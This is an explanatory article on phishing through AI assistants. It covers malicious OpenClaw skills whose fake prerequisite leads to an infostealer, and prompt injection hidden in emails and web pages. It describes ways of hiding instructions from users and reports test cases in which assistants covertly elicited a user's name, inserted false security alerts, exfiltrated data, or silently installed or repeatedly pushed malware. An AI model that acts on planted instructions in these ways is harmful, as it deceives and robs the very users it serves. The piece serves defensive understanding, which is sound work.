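# How AI assistants are used to phish their own users for credentials

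## What agents, skills and credential phishing are

Agent-mediated phishing is online fraud in which an attacker's request reaches a person through an AI assistant they already rely on, rather than directly from the attacker. The request may be to install a program, sign in somewhere or type a password. The attacker plants text where the assistant will read it, or publishes an add-on for the assistant, and the assistant passes the request along during its ordinary work. The goal is usually to obtain a credential, meaning a secret that grants access, such as a password, access token, recovery code or API key (a string of characters that identifies one program to another).

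Trend Micro, a security company, documented a typical case in February 2026. A Mac user adds a skill, or add-on, to OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The skill's instructions require the user to first install a tool named OpenClawCLI, which is fake. With some AI models, the assistant tells the user that this component is missing, and the user installs it. The newly installed malware, not the assistant, then displays a box asking for the user's password, and whatever the user types there goes to the attacker.

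### How an agent works

An agent is an AI assistant that can use tools, for example to read mail, browse the web or run commands on a computer. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: a large language model that plans, tools that carry out the plan, a perception component that turns files and web pages into something the model can use, and a memory. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, lists much the same parts and adds that many agents now connect to their tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

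Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their unread mail. The software around the model combines the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one text. The model outputs a structured message that names the mail tool and what to fetch. The software runs the tool and appends the fetched messages to the text. The model then processes the updated text and either calls another tool or writes the summary. If the agent can also run commands, the same loop can download a program and start it.

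The weakness is that mail written by strangers is appended to the same text as the user's request. Lakera, a company that sells protection for AI systems, describes documents, tool outputs and emails as all flowing into one layer with no reliable separation between data and instruction. Older software can avoid the equivalent problem. A well-written database query keeps the command separate from the values a stranger typed, and the database never executes those values. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers label the parts of the text and train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's, which makes models more likely to follow the user but doesn't guarantee it.

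Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of an email thread with a hidden message asking for a reply that contains the full conversation and earlier attachments. When the user asks Microsoft's assistant Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot compiles the correspondence and sends it out. The user does nothing wrong and need not notice anything. Phishing through an agent also starts with planted instructions, but they lead to a message for the user, and the attack works only if the user acts on it.

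### Skills and registries

A skill is a set of instructions for an agent, written mostly in prose. Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, describes the open format that many agents have adopted. Each skill is a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which holds metadata and free-form instructions, sometimes with scripts and other resources beside it. An everyday example is ticket-work, a skill that standardises how a coding agent fetches a task from a team's tracking software and closes it afterwards. Migdal calls it the sort of utility a team writes once and then forgets about. In Migdal's demonstration, a coding agent loaded the skill along with a ticket, followed instructions in the loaded text and deleted a database table of insurance claims.

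A skill can do this because it works with whatever access the agent already has. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that nothing isolates the skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already signed in to. MCP can put a consent step between an agent and a tool, but that doesn't necessarily help. As Meller points out, a skill's author can ignore MCP and write a terminal command into the instructions or include a script with them.

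Users find skills in a registry, a public catalogue much like an app store. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub. When Meller browsed it around the start of February 2026, the most downloaded skill was one for Twitter. Its description looked normal, but its first step was to install a "required dependency", and the installation links led to data-stealing malware. People take a high download count as a sign of legitimacy, which made the top skill a good place to hide malware. Unit 42 reports that the security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. That percentage doesn't show how many people installed those skills.

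Meller adds that an agent without permission to run commands can still do damage. It can present a malicious prerequisite to its user as the standard installation step, and the user then runs the command by hand.

### Why agents ask for keys

Honest agents routinely ask for secrets, so such a request is not by itself a warning sign. *Phishing the agent* (2026), from the sign-in software company Okta, explains that an agent is useful only if it has access to accounts, databases, files and the web, and that in practice this access means API keys, tokens and passwords. A mail agent needs access to the mailbox, and a skill that posts to a social network needs a key from that network. OWASP describes some agents as working outside the user's sessions, with their own machine accounts and API keys. Somebody has to create and supply those credentials.

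OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it the password. The user still has to sign in and press a button to approve the request, which is an ordinary part of setting up an agent. Installing extra software is also ordinary, since many legitimate tools depend on a separate program, and a Mac may well require the administrator's password before installing one.

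A user setting up an agent expects to be asked for a key, just as an online shopper expects to be asked for a delivery address. A false request can have the same wording as a genuine one. The two differ in who wrote them and where the key will go, and a chat window often shows neither.

### Phishing, ClickFix and infostealers

Phishing means tricking a person into giving up credentials or access by posing as someone they trust. In the classic form, an email that seems to come from a bank links to a copy of the bank's sign-in page, where the victim types their password.

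ClickFix is a newer lure that gets victims to run a harmful command themselves by presenting it as a repair or setup step. Because the victim runs the command, the attacker does not need to find a flaw in the browser. Trend Micro's *Research, News, and Perspectives* describes a campaign by a group it calls KongTuke, which hacked websites and added fake CAPTCHAs, the "prove you are human" checks that people click through without much thought. Meller reports that hundreds of OpenClaw skills spread malware through instructions in this style. A skill with a fake prerequisite is in effect ClickFix with the agent in place of the hacked website.

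The command often installs an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser data, wallets and files and sends them to an attacker. In the OpenClaw case it was Atomic Stealer, which its makers offer to other criminals as a service. According to Trend Micro, Atomic Stealer had previously been spread through ClickFix lures. Meller says such malware takes saved logins, developers' tokens, the keys to cloud accounts and browser cookies, among other things. A website uses a session cookie to recognise someone who has already signed in, so a thief who copies it can often enter the account without the password or the code sent to a phone.

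The fake password box is meant to capture the user's Mac login password. By default, that password also opens the keychain, the encrypted store where a Mac keeps passwords and certificates, so typing it into the box can expose a large share of the user's other passwords.

### Three attacks that share a name

People use "AI phishing" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

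One kind is ordinary phishing in which an outsider uses AI to research a target and write a better message, then sends it by email or chat. Securonix, a security company, says AI helps attackers analyze public profiles faster and fit lures to the victim's role, such as invoices for people in finance. It also cites a 49% rise in phishing through calendar invitations over six months and a 139% rise in reverse-proxy activity against Microsoft 365 accounts. In a reverse-proxy attack, a fake page relays the victim's sign-in to the real one and copies what passes through. Securonix takes these increases as a sign that AI-assisted phishing is spreading, but criminals can use either technique without AI.

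Agents can also be phished themselves, in which case users lose data without being deceived. Okta's researchers gave an agent, running on a model without safety training, a mock website with a form asking for an email address. The agent submitted everything in its credential store: the address, a password, an API key and an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, reported in June that an OpenClaw agent had also been tricked by a phishing attack.

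In agent-mediated phishing, the attacker uses a person's AI agent to deceive that person. The security company Permiso found that text appended to an email could make Copilot's summary of that email display a believable security alert. The recipient sees the alert in the summary panel of an assistant they use every day, without a suspicious sender address beside it. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti told the press that the interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" when it appeared in that panel (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*).

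Real incidents do not always fit only one of these descriptions. In the OpenClaw case, the skill had to fool the agent before anything could reach the user. Trend Micro found that some models then installed the fake tool without telling the user. In those cases, the deception of the user began with the password box, which came directly from the malware. Where the agent did tell its user to install the tool, the case is agent-mediated phishing in the full sense.

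### The names in use

Security practitioners classify the problem as "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". It is the ninth entry (ASI09) in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most serious risks of agents that OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025. In a release-candidate slide, Sotiropoulos, who chairs the list, defines the entry as attackers exploiting users' over-trust in an agent's output "through deception, emotional manipulation, or fake explainability", which leads people to approve unsafe or fraudulent actions. Fake explainability means a plausible but false account of why an action is safe. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe the risk more briefly in the list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as confident, polished explanations misleading human operators into approving harmful actions.

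ASI09 covers more than credential theft. In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned memory entry leads a copilot to declare a supplier's invoice safe, and a finance operator approves the transfer. Shah's summary of the OWASP document, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, lists support agents that persuade users to reveal their credentials. Shah also includes misaligned agents among the possible causes, so the entry covers cases with no outside attacker. SecureFlag's training page on the entry, *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, notes that the agent's influence is hard for investigators to detect afterwards, because the human performs the final action and the logs record the user's approval.

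A malicious skill can span three OWASP categories. It enters through the supply chain, which is ASI04. Planted text that redirects an agent belongs to ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", and ASI09 covers the final step, between the agent and the person.

In an academic study of 303 people, Li and colleagues use a different term, "agent-mediated deception", for attacks in which an attacker compromises an agent and turns it against its own user. They argue that this differs fundamentally from phishing for two reasons. First, people are somewhat suspicious of unsolicited email, but they have given the agent a task and mainly want to know whether it is finished. Second, a phisher deceives the person directly, whereas here the attacker deceives the agent first.

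The contrast is probably too sharp, because criminals have long sent phishing messages from the hacked accounts of colleagues, where the recipient also trusts the sender and may even be waiting for a reply. With an agent, the user also starts the exchange, and the false request can arrive as a step in the user's own task. The research term also covers more than phishing. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a hidden note in a résumé that makes a hiring assistant favour the candidate, without anyone giving up a password. Agent-mediated phishing is the narrower case in which the attacker wants the user's credentials or access and needs the user's help to get them.

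## How a malicious skill makes an agent ask the user to install malware

Each skill that Trend Micro examined in February 2026 was a set of plausible instructions with one false requirement. The skills themselves contained no malware; the harmful program came later from another site.

### A prerequisite that does not exist

The attack starts with a SKILL.md file that looks normal. A notice in the file links to a page that offers a supposedly required tool, the fake OpenClawCLI, for Windows and macOS. "CLI" stands for command-line interface, a program that people operate by typing commands, so the name suggests an official part of OpenClaw.

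So far, the user has seen only the skill's name and description in a registry. The attacker's text is in a file that the user may never open, and the rest of that file tends to be convincing. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, attackers wrote 500 to 700 lines of documentation for such skills, probably with AI, and put the dangerous link under a heading such as "Prerequisites" or "Setup".

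VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, labelled one of these skills benign. The skill contained little to detect, because an honest skill with a real dependency also asks for another program. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. These skills often looked clean but instructed the agent to download and run something from elsewhere, according to The Decoder's summary of the findings, *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. ClawHub has since added automated screening, which catches some of these skills and misses others. A careful user could have looked for OpenClawCLI in OpenClaw's documentation before installing anything.

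### The agent installs the tool or asks the user to

When the user tries to use the skill, the agent reads the instructions and follows the link. According to Trend Micro, OpenClaw visits the page, fetches the installation instruction and may carry it out, depending on the underlying model. The instruction is a single command, most of it encoded so that it looks meaningless to a person. It starts by printing a line about a "setup wizard" with a respectable-looking address. *ClawHavoc* (2026), the report by the security company Koi that gave the wider campaign its name, explains that the command never contacts this address. The address it does contact is in the encoded part.

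If the agent has permission to run commands, it can run this one itself, and the user may see nothing. Otherwise it has to ask the user to run it, which makes the attack phishing through an agent. Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) sketches how the conversation might go with a similar skill. A user asks the agent to check their Gmail. The agent offers to install a Google skill, and the user agrees. The agent then says the skill needs one more utility and gives a link. The user copies a command from the linked page and pastes it into a terminal, the window for typing commands to a computer.

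The requirement came from a stranger's file, but in that conversation the user reads it only in the agent's words, as one more step in a job they asked for. They have also just approved another installation for the same job.

Trend Micro recommends running agents in containers, which are closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach. A container helps if the agent runs the command inside it, but not if the agent persuades the user to run the command in their own terminal, outside the container. Snyk writes that in the attack it studied, "The user executes the code, not the agent."

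### Two models, two outcomes

Trend Micro tested the fake prerequisite on two models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped installing the skill. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, OpenClaw either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install what it called a "driver".

Trend Micro's test shows that the same skill, on the same agent software, can succeed or fail depending on the model. Trend Micro doesn't report the number of runs or a success rate, and newer models have since replaced the two it tested. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about a year and a half before Opus 4.5 came out, so the difference may have as much to do with the models' age as with who made them. An attacker could also reword the prerequisite until a stricter model accepts it.

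When GPT-4o silently installs the skill's prerequisite, the user has no chance to refuse. If it instead asks repeatedly, the user can refuse, but the request comes back, probably because the prerequisite is still in the skill's text and the model processes it again each time it tries to use the skill. A user who wants the task done may well give in on the third or fourth request.

A more capable model isn't automatically safer either. Trend Micro notes that if a model could work out how to run the command but didn't treat outside links as suspicious, the user wouldn't even have to copy the command. In the Opus 4.5 case, the model protected the user by treating the request as suspicious.

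### The check that macOS could have made

The command downloads a script, which then downloads the malware, a program built to run on both Intel Macs and newer ones with Apple's own chips. Apple expects developers to sign their software with a certificate that identifies them. This program had only an "ad hoc" signature, which developers use for testing and which doesn't identify the developer. The macOS security assessment tool rejected the file when Trend Micro tested it, so the operating system had enough information to block it.

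It is less clear whether an ordinary victim would have seen a warning. Trend Micro's account suggests they would, since it describes the next stage as happening if the user "insists" on continuing and ignores the warnings so far. Other analyses suggest they would not. macOS normally attaches a quarantine mark to files that arrive through a web browser, and Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that blocks untrusted software, checks marked files when the user first opens them. Koi traced a script in the same campaign that removed such marks from the malware just before starting it. Meller found the same step behind the most downloaded skill on ClawHub and explains that it was meant to keep Gatekeeper from scanning the file. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) documents it in another skill.

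These are probably versions of one program, because the same random-looking label appears in Koi's sample, in Antiy's and in the data that Trend Micro saw the malware send out. The rejection shows that macOS could recognise the file as unacceptable when someone checked it, but not that macOS blocked the file on victims' computers. A user who pasted the command would not have known that the script was removing the mark, because that instruction was in the script that the command fetched.

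Antivirus software might also have caught the malware, since 26 of 65 engines on VirusTotal detected the sample that Antiy analysed. Trend Micro says its product quarantines the file on arrival, a vendor's claim about its own product but a plausible one for malware this well known. Criminals rent Atomic Stealer on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi, and had earlier spread it through pirated Mac software and poisoned chatbot answers.

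### The malware draws the password box

Once the malware is running, it displays a box for the user to enter their Mac password. The agent doesn't open the box, write its text or receive what the user types.

The malware itself displays the dialog box. Antiy's researchers decrypted the settings stored inside the malware and found the dialog's text next to the address for sending stolen data. When they ran the program, it displayed the box. Trend Micro calls the box a "deceptive human-in-the-loop dialogue", which a reader could mistake for one of OpenClaw's own approval dialogs, because "human in the loop" usually means that a person approves an AI system's actions.

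A rule forbidding the agent to ask for passwords would not have prevented this theft, because the agent never asked for one. A filter on the chat would not have caught the password either. The agent's role was to get the tool installed. If the model refuses to install the tool and doesn't send the user to do it, the password box never appears.

The installation request also makes the password box that follows seem expected. It doesn't involve any secrets and looks like ordinary setup. Antiy thinks people who run AI tools are especially vulnerable to this because they are used to setting up complicated dependencies and no longer look closely at requests to install a helper. A user who has just agreed to install OpenClawCLI can easily assume that the password box appeared because the installer needs permission. If the same box appeared while the computer was idle, the user would have to wonder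 what it was for.

That account of the user's reasoning is inferred from the order of events, and none of the firms that analysed the campaign tested it on people. It also doesn't apply to the silent installations, where a user who had asked the agent for, say, a video summary got a password box with no mention of a new tool. Some users would presumably connect the box with the task they had just given the agent, and others would cancel it. Cancelling is the main defence left at this stage, but it requires the user to notice something wrong with a box that imitates one they have filled in many times.

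Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* describes the attack chain in this wave as malware running quietly in the background with no fake pop-ups. That is true of some skills Bitdefender studied, such as a supposed backup utility that searched for files holding private keys and sent them away. It doesn't fit the Atomic Stealer samples that Trend Micro and Antiy ran.

### A permission the user may already have given

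The last prompt asks whether the program may control Finder, the Mac file browser. Unlike the password box, this prompt appears to come from macOS itself. macOS asks the user before it lets one program control another, and a program that controls Finder can use it to copy files from folders that macOS otherwise protects.

This permission prompt gives a user who has typed the password but is starting to have doubts a chance to stop. The wording comes from the operating system, and a tool for summarising videos has no obvious need to control Finder. But Trend Micro points out that OpenClaw users might already have granted this permission. An agent that tidies the Downloads folder or renames documents has a legitimate use for it.

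The earlier permission can carry over to the malware because macOS generally ties permissions to the application that started a program. A program that the agent launches can therefore use permissions the user gave the agent. If the user has already allowed the agent to control Finder, perhaps weeks earlier and for a different purpose, malware that the agent starts can control Finder too without macOS asking the user again.

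If the user pastes the command into a terminal, whether the Finder prompt appears depends on whether the terminal application already has the permission. The prompt is therefore more likely to appear for someone who rarely uses a terminal. An attacker benefits either way, because the prompt may not appear when the agent runs the command, and a container around the agent doesn't confine a command the user runs.

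### What the malware takes

After that, the malware runs invisibly, with no further prompts. Trend Micro watched it collect the username and password, the passwords and private keys in the Apple keychain, and Apple Notes. It also copied text files, spreadsheets, PDFs and KeePass password databases from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. It can take cookies, saved passwords and saved credit cards from 19 browsers, messages from Telegram and Discord, and files from more than 150 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It packs the stolen data into a ZIP file and uploads it to the attackers' server.

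Developers often keep API keys in .env files, including the keys an agent uses to access its language model. This version of Atomic Stealer didn't steal these files, and Trend Micro couldn't explain why. But Koi found a skill from another attacker in the registry that posed as a weather tool, read OpenClaw's own .env file and sent the contents away without asking the user for anything.

Software that monitors outgoing traffic can detect the upload, as Trend Micro's service did when the ZIP file went out. The alert lets a security team isolate the computer, though some passwords may already have been stolen. The variant doesn't set itself to run again after a restart, which makes it easier to remove, but one run is enough to collect everything. Meller advises anyone who ran such an installer to replace the stolen secrets first, starting with browser sessions and developer tokens. Unit 42 describes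 some other skills in the early wave, fake auto-updaters that scheduled their own command to run repeatedly, so the attackers kept their access even after the user deleted the skill.

### Instructions for agents and instructions for people

Many of the campaign's skills are written for a human reader, although Trend Micro presents the campaign as a shift from deceiving people to manipulating agents, which is right for the behaviour it observed. Koi quotes a skill with instructions for Mac users to visit a page, copy a script and paste it into Terminal, and for Windows users to download a ZIP file and open it with a supplied password. The password keeps antivirus scanners from looking inside the file. OpenSourceMalware shows a skill with a large boxed warning about a "critical requirement" that includes instructions to choose an operating system. The warning is repeated in the setup and troubleshooting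 sections and in the summary.

Someone browsing ClawHub could read this text and follow it before any agent had processed the skill. The attack would then be ordinary ClickFix on a new kind of website, and the agent would play no part in the deception. Antiy classifies the campaign in roughly this way, calling the technique "ClickFix 2.0" and stressing that the deception works through a document instead of through downloads by OpenClaw.

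Unit 42 describes early skills whose prerequisite block instructed the agent, rather than the user, to decode and execute a command. Bitdefender found skills that ran hidden commands once installed, as well as a "Base Trading Agent" that told its users to download and run a separate program. Koi's audit found two skills with a working search tool for a betting market and a backdoor buried deep in the code. Using the tool as advertised triggered the backdoor, with no prerequisite and no request to anyone.

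A person may read a skill's prerequisite notice on the registry page, an agent may repeat it to the user, or an agent may act on it directly. The outcome depends on the model, the agent's permissions and how the user found the skill. The published totals of malicious skills therefore don't measure how many agents asked their users to install malware. Trend Micro's test with GPT-4o is the most direct evidence that an agent does ask. Snyk's Gmail conversation illustrates how the attack works and is not a log from a victim's computer.

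### How many skills there were

The first malicious skill in Antiy's timeline appeared on ClawHub on 27 January 2026, and mass uploading began on 31 January. Koi published its findings the next day, after the researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help audit every skill in the registry. Koi listed 341 malicious skills, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign that it named ClawHavoc. Trend Micro's 39 skills overlap heavily with Koi's list, so adding the two figures would count many skills twice.

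| Source | Date in 2026 | What it covered | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Mostly uploads from 31 January to 2 February | 386 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Everything ever published on ClawHub | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | ClawHub after it grew past 10,700 skills | 824 |
| Trend Micro | February | Skills that led to the fake command-line tool | 39 |
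| Trend Micro | February | Malicious skills found on GitHub | Over 2,200 |

The firms' counts differ partly because Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already removed. Even for the same account, Bitdefender counted 199 skills and Antiy counted 390. Koi's second count is more than double its first, but the registry nearly quadrupled between the two, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8%.

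The number of skills also exaggerates the number of separate attacks. Two accounts published about 90% of Antiy's total. OpenSourceMalware found that one of them had published 28 copies of the same auto-updater, adding a few random characters to each name. Copying a skill takes little effort, and it leaves the attackers with other copies when the registry removes one. Trend Micro found that the code of the 39 skills it had identified was still in ClawHub's GitHub repository after they were removed from the registry, and the malicious skills were also available on other skill sites.

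### Later waves

The fake prerequisite remained in use after the first cleanup. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting site for traders. They used the same kind of prerequisite and the same detour through a text-sharing site as the February skills, but with a new server and a different infostealer. A third delivered Atomic Stealer from the original server, which was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it. Of the other two, one made money by steering users to financial products through paid referral links, and the other by pooling agents' cryptocurrency for a token scheme. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

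Later campaigns relied less on asking the user. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported research by the security company Zenity Labs on attackers who cloned skills and only later added credential-stealing code. A user who checked such a skill at installation would have found nothing wrong.

The newest campaign, which the security company AIR Security described on 26 November, puts the malware in the skill itself, so the agent doesn't need to ask the user to install a prerequisite. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attackers have published "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents since July. These copies contain a Windows program that runs when the user installs or uses the skill. The program loads a trojan that bypasses the Windows prompt for administrator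 approval and can fetch a module for stealing data. AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories carrying the malware, but 413 were copies of other repositories, and some had nothing to do with skills, including a fake version of the game GTA VI. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the fake skills was still listed on the site skills.sh after passing three security scans.

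Attackers who can run their program without anyone's help have no reason to ask the user to install it, since the user might refuse. The fake prerequisite is still useful when the agent can't run programs, or when a scanner would detect a program packed inside the skill.

### Downloads and victims

The firms that studied the OpenClaw campaign report downloads, but none has published a count of infected computers or stolen passwords. OpenSourceMalware attributes almost 7,000 downloads to one account, whose skills had become some of the most downloaded on ClawHub. Antiy found 60 skills from another account still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. Zenity Labs' figure for one family of skills in August was 1.7 million.

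Attackers can inflate these download counts. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a January demonstration in which researchers exploited flaws in the registry's interface to push the count for their own poisoned skill past 4,000 within an hour.

Even a genuine download does not mean that anything was stolen. The user still has to try the skill, and the agent or the user has to run the installer. Someone must also type the password into the box for the malware to steal everything Trend Micro describes. Some people will have dropped out at every step, but there are no figures for how many. The number of victims could also exceed ClawHub's download count, because other sites carried copies of the same skills.

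Other figures don't show that anyone fell victim to a malicious skill. The hundreds of detections that Bitdefender reports in corporate environments are of OpenClaw itself, not malicious skills. In the November campaign, the attackers used a stolen GitHub token to put malware into 20 repositories belonging to a real developer. That developer was a victim, but the token may have been stolen some other way than through a skill.

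The attackers themselves may have a fairly exact count of victims on their server. In the upload that Trend Micro recorded, the malware sent the stolen files with a user number and a build label, probably so that the service's operators could tell which customer was responsible for the theft.

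## Other ways an attacker's request reaches the user through an assistant

An attacker can also get a request to an assistant's user without publishing a skill. A hidden line in an email can change the summary an assistant writes. An attacker can sign up as a Microsoft customer, build an assistant and run it at a Microsoft web address. Anyone can also publish a ChatGPT or Grok conversation as a web page, even one in which the chatbot recommends a command that installs malware. Researchers have made the first two methods work in tests, but only the published conversations have a confirmed victim.

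### Hidden text in mail and web pages

The attacker here needs control of some text that the assistant will process, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, but doesn't need access to the assistant or the victim's account. The text contains an indirect prompt injection. If the injection works, the assistant's reply includes whatever the attacker wants the user to read.

An early demonstration used Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in 2023. Microsoft's Edge browser could show the chatbot in a sidebar with access to the page the user had open. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) put instructions in a page's HTML comments, which are notes in the source code that a browser doesn't display. They then chatted with the bot as an ordinary visitor might.

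In one test, Bing Chat's hidden instructions were to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for that day and about their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, with an access code it had supposedly generated for the user. The code was roughly the name spelled backwards, so following the link would have passed the name to the attacker. The instructions hadn't mentioned journalism, communities or codes. Bing Chat could also ask for the name again if the user didn't give it at first.

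In another test, which used ordinary phishing, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a free Amazon gift card and had to verify their account to claim it, adding "Hurry up, this offer is valid only for a limited time." Greshake and colleagues describe two ways to then steal the password. The user could type it into the chat, and the chatbot would put it into a link that carried it to the attacker, or the chatbot could link to a fake sign-in page under an innocent-looking label. In a malware version, Bing Chat presented the harmful link as an urgent security update for Edge. A less conspicuous version listed the link among suggestions for further reading at the end of a normal answer.

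Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a known trick for bypassing its rules, but accepted the same trick when it came from a web page. Microsoft had evidently designed the filter to catch misuse by users and had not accounted for attacks through websites.

The researchers played both attacker and victim in these tests, and they kept the doctored pages on their own computers. The tests therefore show that a chatbot of that period would pass on an attacker's request, but not how many users would comply. Greshake and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that people might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email, because nobody had experience of such attacks yet.

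### False warnings in email summaries

Two years later, the same technique worked on Google's email assistant. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that an unnamed researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. The attacker adds a paragraph in white, size-zero type to an otherwise harmless email. The recipient sees a blank space at most. When they choose "Summarize this email", Gemini receives the underlying HTML, where it can read the hidden paragraph as easily as the rest.

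The paragraph was an instruction to add a warning to the end of the summary, wrapped in markup that made it look like an administrator's order. Gemini added the warning in the attacker's exact words. According to the warning, someone had compromised the user's Gmail password, and the user should call a phone number and quote a reference code.

The email contained no link or attachment for a spam filter to examine, and the summary included no request for a password. The user would reveal the password later, on the phone, to someone posing as Google support staff.

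Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate, because an attacker can send the email in bulk but still needs each victim to act. Google had published defences after similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, but the technique still worked in July 2025. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Google was adding further protections and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

Permiso's false security alerts in Microsoft Copilot, from March 2026, follow the same pattern. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reports that the result depended heavily on where the user asked for the summary. The researchers first tried a short email with an undisguised instruction to end the summary with a film catchphrase. Copilot detected the instruction and refused to summarise the email. With a longer, more natural email, the Summarize button in Outlook often ignored the instruction but sometimes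 let fragments of it through. The Copilot side panel in Outlook was usually more cautious, though it complied in some email programs. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat application, was the most likely to add the attacker's text to an otherwise normal summary.

Few users would expect the same brand of assistant to be easier to attack in one window than in another. If the assistant refuses a user's first attempt, the user may also try again in Teams, where the attack is more likely to work.

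In these tests, a user could leak data to the attacker without typing anything. Permiso got Copilot to search for the user's recent Teams messages with a colleague and put material from them into the link under the false alert. Clicking "Verify your Identity" would have sent that material to the attacker before any sign-in page loaded. Permiso notes that the outcome in practice would depend on the user's permissions and the organisation's other protections. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within a week of the first report in January and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March 2026.

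The fix applied only to Copilot. In late May, Permiso showed that text on a GitHub project page could make ChatGPT write a genuine summary of the project, followed by a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account and a link. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) explains that ChatGPT displayed working links and images from the summarised page in its own reply. The images could include QR codes, and a user who scans one opens the phishing page on their phone, where the web filter on their work computer often can't block it.

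### Phishing emails written for two readers

The attacks described so far all came from researchers. On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described its analysis of a phishing email that was part of a real campaign and contained hidden instructions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation.

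The email had a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message, and hidden text for the assistant. Mail scanners struggle to look inside a locked file, and opening this one would lead to malware or credential theft. The assistant doesn't ask for a credential in this version. But if the recipient had ignored the email, the assistant could still describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary, and the recipient might go back and open it.

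Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden block instructing the assistant to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details. This attack targets money rather than credentials, but it shows what the attacker gains. According to *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), the attacker wants to turn the request "into the assistant's recommendation".

Barracuda found that attackers often hid such text in HTML comments or made it invisible with styling. They also encoded it or used zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Arntz points out that these tricks work only if the hidden text reaches the model, which depends on how each tool extracts an email's contents. Passing on only the visible words would defeat most of them, but flattening the whole message into plain text could make things worse, because the model would then get the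 hidden text without any sign that the sender had hidden it.

Attackers did send these emails, but the published accounts don't show that they worked. The accounts describe only what an assistant "could" do with the hidden text, and Barracuda didn't report how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails more than a year earlier, so criminals have at least kept trying.

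Hidden instructions in a phishing email may be meant for a system other than the recipient's assistant. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a campaign of fake password-expiry notices whose hidden text was apparently meant to confuse automated security analysis. The recipient still faced an ordinary phishing email. Counting every phishing email with hidden instructions as an attack through the user's assistant would therefore overstate the number of those attacks.

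### How often attackers try this on the web

Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages, for familiar prompt-injection phrases. Gemini sorted the matches, and people checked the results. Most were pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, or notices asking AI systems to stay away. Google found a few attempts to steal data, but they were crude, and some looked like website owners experimenting. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

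*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page for every 100,000 addresses. Most of the instructions followed a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of the HTML that a browser doesn't display.

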